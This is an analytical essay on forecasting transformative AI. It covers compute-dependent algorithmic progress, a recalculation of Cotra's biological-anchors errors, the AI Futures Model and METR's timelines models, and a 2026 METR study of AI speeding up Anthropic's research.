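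Compute may also limit which methods researchers discover. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help small models little or even harm them.

Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is an example of a compute-dependent advance. Tests in 2019 mostly used small models that had memory to spare, so its value became clear only when models grew. The team also tested three compute-independent methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Together, these cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The team used published work to estimate that the Transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

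Josephson concluded that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain. That figure depends heavily on the Transformer and its derivatives, which were nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found. The team ran its own tests at only one model size, so it relied largely on the literature to separate compute-dependent from compute-independent advances.

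Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few companies could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a leading company's "small" experiment may now use hundreds of H100 chips, which is enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Nine took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Among the rest, the compute used grew 2.5x a year, faster than the price of compute fell.

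A limit of either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests at large scale. He also gave every innovation equal weight, so the half that researchers could have found under either limit might have contributed much less than half of the gain.

Researchers discovered the Transformer with little compute, even though, on Gundlach and colleagues' curves, its advantage grows more with compute than any other method's. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, about one eighty-thousandth of V3's training compute. Josephson's argument therefore holds better for testing and exploiting new methods than for inventing them.

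### What happens if compute growth slows?

Whitfill and colleagues, whose estimate of 3.5x a year appeared among the newer figures, built a model in which compute drives algorithmic progress directly. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute and that better algorithms come from experiments:

growth of algorithms ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and A is the efficiency of algorithms so far. The positive exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate, with both rates in orders of magnitude per year. The time horizon then grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute:

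growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The exponent γ, measured in the Llama and Qwen families, is 0.454. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, because algorithmic progress slows along with the growth of training runs.

The difference from the usual formula is large. If compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year and closes a gap of six orders of magnitude in 5.6 years. If compute growth slows to 2x a year and efficiency still grows 3x, closing the gap takes 7.7 years. If efficiency growth also slows in proportion, to about 1.7x a year, it takes 11 years.

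Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth.

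They also tested two changes to the model:

- They added human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress. Halving compute growth then lowered the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.
- They let the returns to compute diminish, as their data on the two families weakly suggested. The delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

The result follows largely from the assumption that experiments are the bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers speed up progress without more compute. Their evidence from Llama and Qwen supports a steady relation between compute and horizon when methods stay the same. It doesn't test whether more experiments cause better algorithms, and they noted that other models would fit it too. Past data can't easily answer that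 question, because compute grew as algorithms improved throughout the period.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a rare case where a better model probably used less training compute than the one before it. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. OpenAI did not publish the training compute for either model.

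Epoch AI attributes the difference to reasoning training. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform equally well, at about a ninth of the total cost. OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have required more time, experiments and training data while competitors were catching up.

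GPT-5 isn't evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extrapolates from Meta's Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from using ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. It finds that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as predicted or better. The new form of post-training brought larger gains per dollar.

Forecasts that dated new capabilities only by the largest training run would have tracked the wrong models after GPT-4. Over the next two and a half years, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs grew about 5x a year.

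OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are counted along with the final training run. This is consistent with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which experiments reduce the compute needed for the final run.

OpenAI couldn't have repeated the saving in training compute for long. Developers had been scaling up the compute for reasoning training roughly tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it after eight months, and further increases then add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

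### Which version of the compute-centric view survives?

The scaling experiments support the idea that growth in compute drives AI progress, but they are evidence against treating algorithms as a separate multiplier. If the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale, a forecast that assumes slowing compute growth and a constant rate of algorithmic progress will predict advances too early. Whitfill and colleagues' projections show how large this error could be, but only if experiments are the bottleneck.

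GPT-5 and distillation count against using the final training run as the measure of compute. In both cases, much of the compute missing from the final run went into experiments or a teacher model, so a forecast based on a developer's total research compute can account for them. Better data is harder to account for, because a company can pay doctors and programmers to write training examples that improve a model without increasing any measure of compute.

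## Did underestimating algorithmic progress cause the early models' error?

In 2020, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 1.2 to 1.4 times as efficient each year, depending on the anchor. Epoch AI later estimated about 3 times. Underestimating algorithmic progress was the largest error in her growth rates, but it explains only about half of the gap between her assumed growth in effective compute and Epoch AI's estimate. She also assumed slower growth in physical compute, and some critics think her worst mistake was greatly overestimating how much compute would be needed.

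### How Cotra chose her rate

Scott Alexander reprints Cotra's reasoning in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post-mortem. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's image-classifier study, whose 16-month halving time rests on only six models. The same study gave a second trend, for commercial software that solves mixed integer programs, a class of optimisation problems. On fixed hardware, this software's solving time halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

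Cotra knew of one other systematic study, Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields. She didn't examine it in detail, because it mostly predated the deep-learning boom and its results were hard to convert into the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied instead on her adviser Paul Christiano, who thought the survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Her evidence implied yearly gains of about 1.3x to 1.9x. She chose rates near the bottom of that range because she doubted that researchers could optimise directly for a system nobody had trained, and because she thought a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before its total compute requirement halved. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way. She had spent less time on algorithmic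 progress than on any of the model's other three main inputs.

Other measurements showed faster progress. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that Hernandez and Brown, her main source in 2020, had themselves found shorter doubling times for some Transformers and game-playing systems. Also in 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of about 2.5x a year. Cotra could not have known of their estimate in 2020.

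### Alexander's post-mortem, recalculated

Alexander compares the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson assumed with Epoch AI's later figures, which he takes from Crox's re-run of Davidson's model. He concludes that the two forecasters were close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong on algorithms. In his words, they expected AI to get 3.6x better every year, and it actually got 10.7x better.

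The 3.6x is a mistake, because Alexander's explanation of the 10.7x shows that 3.6x is Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute alone. Cotra's factors multiply to about 2.4x, so her error was larger than he states. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributed.

| Input | Cotra's yearly factor | Later yearly factor | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
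| Algorithms | about 1.3 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Length of training runs | not included | 1.5 | 27% |
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5% |
| **Effective compute** | **about 2.4** | **10.7** | **100%** |

The separate row for the length of training runs is misleading because Cotra defined spending as the dollars that the largest training run could spend on compute, which already covers longer runs. A run that uses the same chips for 1.5 times as long costs 1.5 times as much. Together, the two rows account for 40% of the difference and give a later growth rate of about 2.6x a year, compared with her 1.4x. Alexander therefore understated her error on spending growth and was too harsh about her omission of run length.

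The table below illustrates when these rates would lead to transformative AI, assuming constant growth from 2020. Alexander describes the gap between 2020's largest models and transformative AI as twelve orders of magnitude, which roughly matches Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Her short-horizon anchor implies about eight, and her long-horizon anchor about fifteen.

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth | 8 orders | 12 orders | 15 orders |
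|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4x | 2041 | 2052 | 2060 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 5.5x | 2031 | 2036 | 2040 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.6x | 2032 | 2038 | 2043 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7x | 2028 | 2032 | 2035 |

Over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the forecast from 2052 to 2036, and correcting only the growth of physical compute moves it to 2038. The first result seems to support Alexander's claim that fixing the algorithmic number alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's. But whichever correction comes first appears to explain most of the error, because faster growth from any source shortens a long wait.

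About a third of the error on algorithms, on a log scale, arose because Cotra assumed slower progress than her main source had found. If she had used the 16-month halving time without adjustment, the illustration would give 2045. The other two-thirds came from the difference between the rate of progress measured on AlexNet and Epoch AI's later estimate for language models.

### What the calculation leaves out

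The constant-growth dates match Cotra's published median of 2052 partly by luck, because her model included faster spending growth before 2025 and limits on later growth. Both differences matter for judging what caused the error.

Cotra expected a training run costing about $1 billion by 2025. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. Together, these assumptions imply a largest run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, took roughly 2 × 10²⁶. Her forecast of physical compute was therefore close for the first five years, though two errors offset each other. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, well below the $1 billion Cotra expected. Cotra also later found that she had underestimated the compute a dollar bought in 2020 by almost a factor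 of ten.

The 1.4x in the first table is her spending trend for the years after 2025, while the figures it is compared with describe the years before. Between 2020 and 2025, the period that can be checked, nearly all of the error in her growth rates was in algorithms. At 3x a year, efficiency would have risen about 240-fold over those years. Her medium-horizon anchor assumed that compute requirements would halve every two years, which gives less than a sixfold rise. The difference is a factor of about 43, which would take about four years to make up at the growth rates she assumed for later years. The rest of the move from 2052 to 2032 depends on another forecast, that effective compute will keep growing at 10.7x a year.

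Her caps on algorithmic progress are another problem for Alexander's diagnosis. At 3x a year, progress would reach her cap of three orders of magnitude for the medium-horizon anchor by about 2026, compared with about 2040 at her own rate. If the caps were hard limits, the compute requirement after 2040 would be the same at either rate.

At Cotra's assumed rates, the other anchors also reach their caps by about 2053. A faster rate with the same caps would therefore have raised her probabilities for the 2020s and 2030s but barely moved the median. To get an earlier median from better algorithms, she would have had to raise the caps as well as the rate, and Alexander's post-mortem discusses only the rate.

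The 3x estimate is uncertain, and several studies found faster progress, including Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). If the true rate is Ho's best guess of 10x a year, algorithms account for 75% of the difference in growth rates instead of 55%. At 2x a year, they account for 39%. These shares also depend on the assumption that algorithms and compute are independent. If the gains from better methods depend on larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments suggest, part of the error on algorithms resulted from the error on compute.

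Alexander also has no actual arrival date to compare with the forecast. He writes that the corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In the illustration, Cotra's original median of 2052 and the fully corrected 2032 would both be off by ten years if transformative AI arrived in 2042, and Cotra's would be closer if it arrived later. The growth rates can be checked against measurements, but agreement with current opinion shows only that forecasters now use similar assumptions.

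### Was the compute requirement the real failure?

A reply to Alexander in February 2026 argued that the hard part of the forecast was estimating how much compute the target would take, and that Cotra had got this seriously wrong. Crox's re-run gives this view some support. Epoch AI's growth figures alone gave a date of late 2034 in Davidson's model. Crox reached 2030, the date Alexander attributes to those figures, only by also lowering the compute requirement.

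Kokotajlo had made the same criticism years earlier. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's 2020 announcement of her report, he called the report the best thing anyone had written on the subject, but he thought the compute requirement should be substantially lower and worried that it would fall faster than she projected. He later said that he had put his own values into her spreadsheet at the time and got a median of about 2030.

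The reply's main objection is to how Cotra arrived at the requirement. Multiplying several rough guesses can work well because some errors cancel. If five guesses are each off by a factor of about two, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this fails if even one guess has no connection to the quantity it stands for. The reply's example is the evolution anchor, because nematode worms account for most of its computation but have little to do with how humans became intelligent. The reply argues that an analyst who kept such an anchor probably had no reliable way of choosing the others.

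Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the forecast. The reply compares this to an economist who predicts ordinary growth but assigns a 10% probability to the Second Coming and another 10% to helpful aliens. Those extremes also cancel out, but nobody would trust the middle of that forecast.

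Alexander adds that the choice of horizon matters little on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, but that is true only if growth is fast. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 19 years to close at Cotra's growth rates and about seven years at 10.7x a year. Her low growth rate therefore meant that any mistake about the requirement threw the forecast off by much more.

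He also argues that the short-horizon anchor, which assumes a horizon of seconds, is ruled out because models already handle tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. He confuses Cotra's effective horizon, which concerns feedback during training, with METR's time horizon, which concerns the tasks a finished model can do. Developers train language models mostly by predicting the next word, where feedback is nearly immediate, and those models can now do hours-long tasks. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor. Developers also haven't reached the anchor's 10³¹ FLOP. Assuming algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, GPT-4.5's training run was equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

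Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement could still be the larger error. With her growth rates unchanged, the illustration gives 2032 only if the requirement is around 10²⁷ FLOP, between seven and eight orders of magnitude below her medium-horizon anchor. But nobody can measure the requirement until someone has built the system. The case against her estimate therefore rests mainly on newer judgements about what AI needs, whereas the case against her growth rates rests partly on data from real models.

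### Cotra's revision to 2040

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons did not include a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress.

The most important part of the revision was a change in which system had to be built first. In 2020, she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought a system that could automate most of the work of developing AI would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made progress ten times as fast could build it in one.

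Her next reason was that she now doubted the first transformative systems would need training on many long learning tasks. She had expected a transformative model to need to learn new skills efficiently, and thought developers would have to use such tasks to teach it how. That had raised her estimate of the effective horizon to several hours. She still saw little evidence that this training would require only modest compute.

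She also gave weight to a new possibility, that the compute required might be about what it takes to scale a language model up to roughly the size of a brain. This implies a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her old short-horizon anchor. Compute is proportional to the horizon, so the requirement falls 32-fold, equivalent to about four years of growth at her original rates.

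Algorithms came further down Cotra's list of reasons for revising her forecast. She wrote that she had not thought much about her trends for algorithms, chip prices and spending. She now expected extra investment, and help from AI itself, to speed up research on both algorithms and chips. Her last reason was a correction to the 2020 price of compute, which changed her forecast by less than three years. Her account is therefore closer to that of the critics of her compute requirement than to Alexander's post-mortem.

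One of Cotra's reasons for a later date was the Chinchilla rule, a better way to divide training compute between a model's size and its data. She had anchored the model's size to the brain, and the rule implied that a model of that size needed more data than she had assumed. This result is odd, because a better training method should bring AI closer or at worst make no difference. A commenter objected that developers could keep using the old method if it were cheaper. The update makes sense only if a transformative model must be about as large as a brain and trained on the ideal amount of data for its size.

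### How the critics' objections have held up

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, and Alexander set out Yudkowsky's objections in a 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors, and he also argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a new paradigm before then. In the 2026 post-mortem, Alexander treats this as a prediction that either existing methods would succeed early or something would replace them. He thinks existing methods are succeeding early, so Yudkowsky was right to expect a date before 2050 even though his new paradigm has not appeared.

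According to the reply to Alexander, reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they let GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Alexander considers this a kink in the trend, too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply partly agreed with Alexander, because letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

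Yudkowsky's general doubt about forecasts pointing to the 2050s has held up better than his reason for it. He predicted an advance that no multiplier could represent, but Ho and Berg could still express the first gain from reasoning training as roughly a tenfold saving in compute.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist described Cotra's model as a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. Chip prices accounted for only 5% of her error in growth rates, the smallest share of any factor. But Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that Cotra's forecast for algorithms was based on little research and relied on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander agrees with the broader point that an elaborate model can depend on one or two poorly researched numbers.

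Rerunning Cotra's model with other people's forecasts supports this. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting project, predicted several of the model's inputs. Using their values for chips, spending and algorithms moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090, even though Cotra's detailed brain-based estimate of the compute requirement stayed the same. Their spending forecasts were especially poor. By one estimate, GPT-4's training cost in 2022 already exceeded what they expected for 2024.

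Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised how Cotra handled uncertainty. She had used fixed values for the rates at which algorithms improved and compute prices fell, but he thought she needed distributions that could change over time. In 2022, with two more years of data than she had, he also correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed.

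*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her distribution for the compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and expresses doubt that her arguments should make anyone much more certain about the date. Yet for each anchor, she used a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander thinks a formal analysis using distributions might have shown how much that rate mattered and led her to give early dates more weight. Her model had put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as his current median.

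A distribution would have helped only if it was wide enough. The halving times in Cotra's evidence ranged from 13 to 36 months. With her other growth rates, that range gives dates from 2042 to 2053 in the twelve-order illustration. Epoch AI's later estimate corresponds to a halving time of under eight months, shorter than any she cited. To include it, she would have had to allow for language models improving much faster than any field researchers had measured by then.

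## How do the newer models treat algorithmic progress, and what has moved them?

Cotra fixed the rate of algorithmic progress in advance and derived the compute requirement from the brain, and critics have blamed each of these choices for the late date she forecast. In December 2025, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model, which drops both. It still measures progress in effective compute, but it derives the required level from the length of tasks that AI can already do and calculates algorithmic progress from the resources a company puts into research.

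### The AI Futures Model

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute this requires from METR's measurements of time horizon. The forecaster guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, then extrapolates the trend in existing models to estimate how much effective compute that horizon would take. In December, Kokotajlo guessed a horizon of three years at 80% reliability.

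METR had extended the trend by assuming that horizons keep doubling at a constant rate. AI Futures Project saw three reasons the rate could change. Growth in compute and staff could slow as companies run short of chips, money or energy. AI help with research could speed up progress. And an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the group lets each doubling take less effective compute than the last. As in the *AI 2027* model, the date depends heavily on how quickly that requirement shrinks. When Kokotajlo assumed a plain exponential trend instead, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

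In the model, research raises software efficiency and has three inputs: labour, experiment compute and research taste. Labour includes human programmers and AI agents. Experiment compute limits how many ideas the company can test. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment contributes. Better AI adds labour and eventually taste, which raises software efficiency and so produces better AI. New ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises, which works against this loop.

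Taste defines the second milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Coding matters less from then on, because even unlimited programmers have to wait for experiments to run.

In most of the newer model's simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI, whereas in Cotra's forecast algorithms supplied only about a third of the growth in effective compute. The newer model has no separate input for data and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thought modelling data properly would probably make his forecast dates a little later.

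Although the new model gave software a larger role, its dates were later than those of *AI 2027*'s original model. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change from the *AI 2027* model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
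| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

The two-year delay has two causes. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency grew twice as fast from then on. The new model includes diminishing returns, so a single doubling of research effort speeds up progress only for a while, and sustaining the faster pace takes ever more effort. Lifland and his colleagues also lowered their estimate of how much partly automated coding helps. About half of that reduction came from fixing a bug in the old model.

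Lifland and Kokotajlo both weighed the model's output against their own judgment. With Lifland's settings, the model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he added about a year and a half, mostly to allow for mistakes he might have missed. Kokotajlo felt that the milestone could not be more than five years away, but he had come to think his intuitions were probably wrong and kept the model's median of late 2029.

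### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and it leaves out time horizon and starts directly from a rate of algorithmic progress. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined for a forecast to depend on it as much as the AI Futures Model does. In that model, changing only how quickly successive doublings of time horizon get shorter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

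The model has two equations:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further gains turn into automation.

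The second equation alone gives a rough date for 99% automation. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, AI does 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85. The ratio of automated to remaining tasks is then 0.6, and it must rise 165-fold to reach 99, its value at 99% automation. Effective compute therefore has to rise by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing 5x a year and compute 2.6x, so effective compute was growing 13x a year. At that pace, the two-million-fold increase takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031.

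The full simulation adds help from automation, ideas becoming harder to find, and slower compute growth after 2029. Its median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032 (mid-2032 in Kwa's list of observations).

The 5x is one of several inputs that Kwa called educated guesses, which he took from other models and from asking around. In the rough calculation, 3x a year would move the date to early 2033 and 10x to mid-2030, so the unresolved difference between those two estimates of algorithmic progress shifts the date by about two and a half years. Kwa said the two main uncertainties in any such forecast are the measurement of algorithmic progress and how much real work a given amount of effective compute can automate.

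He assumed that capabilities never grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do, that AI never automates quite all of the research, and that progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. All three assumptions tend to make the predicted date later. He still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hit a wall or people deliberately slowed it.

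The two models' similar dates only weakly confirm each other, because Kwa built his model from components of the larger one and borrowed some of its guesses. He also saw no practical way to test his model against past data, because the main effect it models is the automation of research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

Cheap training did not cause any of the revisions that AI Futures Project published in 2026, or the shift to later dates in December 2025, which came mostly from changes to the model. It could have mattered by showing that the leading companies' software efficiency was improving faster than the forecasters had assumed, but none of them gave that as a reason for revising.

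In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes these changes mainly to faster progress in coding by AI agents. METR had revised its set of tasks, and the new version showed a steeper trend. New models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had also kept up the fast pace of progress since 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

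Kokotajlo also now thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year instead of three, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That removes 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by about six months at four months per doubling, or less if doublings get shorter. Most of his revision of about a year and a half therefore came from the faster trend.

The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to evidence from outside benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies continued to predict that AI would automate their work even sooner than Kokotajlo or Lifland expected.

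The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) addressed the weakness Kwa had criticised. Lifland and colleagues could not say what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so they added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version of the method assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals:

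months to wait = doubling time × log2(gain needed / gain today)

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. He put the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus 1) at five months. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

Current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April. Assuming the same doubling time, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2029 if uplift today is 1.2x, and in September 2027 if it is 4x.

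For the revenue method, they extrapolated the relation between capability and the leading AI company's revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

All three methods gave similar dates, and the medians moved only slightly. Kokotajlo's median became November 2027 and Lifland's became January 2030. Brendan Halstead, giving his first forecast, chose January 2029. These dates assume that companies go as fast as technically possible.

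The August update also replaced effective compute with the Epoch Capabilities Index in the website's default display. A note on the new display calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". Estimating how much compute a better method saves also requires choosing a measure of capability. But the model's underlying calculation changed little. The index is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, starting at 161 in August and rising 15 points a year.

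### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision followed a METR study of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the study.

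METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4x. METR suggested that the result fell because the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about 2x on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

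The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI finds that progress on three of four measures of AI capability has sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which first appeared about six months into METR's baseline period. If progress was unusually slow early in that period, the later speed-up looks larger than it should. METR listed a slow historical rate among the ways it could be wrong.

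Another objection is that Anthropic's progress may have jumped once instead of becoming permanently faster. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus series. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules that out and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. A jump may therefore explain some but not all of the 1.9x speed-up.

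METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR considered this figure tentative and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make major contributions to the main parts of model training without human help.

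Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

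### Why the model had given this less than a 4% chance

AI Futures Project calculated that METR's findings implied a speed-up of about 1.7x from AI alone. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure: 1.9x is 0.9 above normal progress, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. The project's forecasts were less than three months old, and even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

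Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a moderate speed-up of overall progress requires a very large speed-up of researchers. AI assistance speeds up only the software part of the growth in effective compute. Doubling total growth therefore requires software to improve three times as fast if it supplies half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds.

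Researchers' labour is only one input to software progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimated that software progress would need to be two to three times faster, which would require four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raised her labour estimate to about 10x for a company that had kept up the pace for months. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x.

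Applying the same steps to a 1.7x speed-up gives software progress of 2x to 2.4x and a four- to sixfold increase in labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kokotajlo's August settings put coding uplift at 2x, which would grow to about 2.5x by November, and coding is only part of a researcher's job. So even the most optimistic forecaster in the group was assuming roughly half the uplift that METR's result seemed to require.

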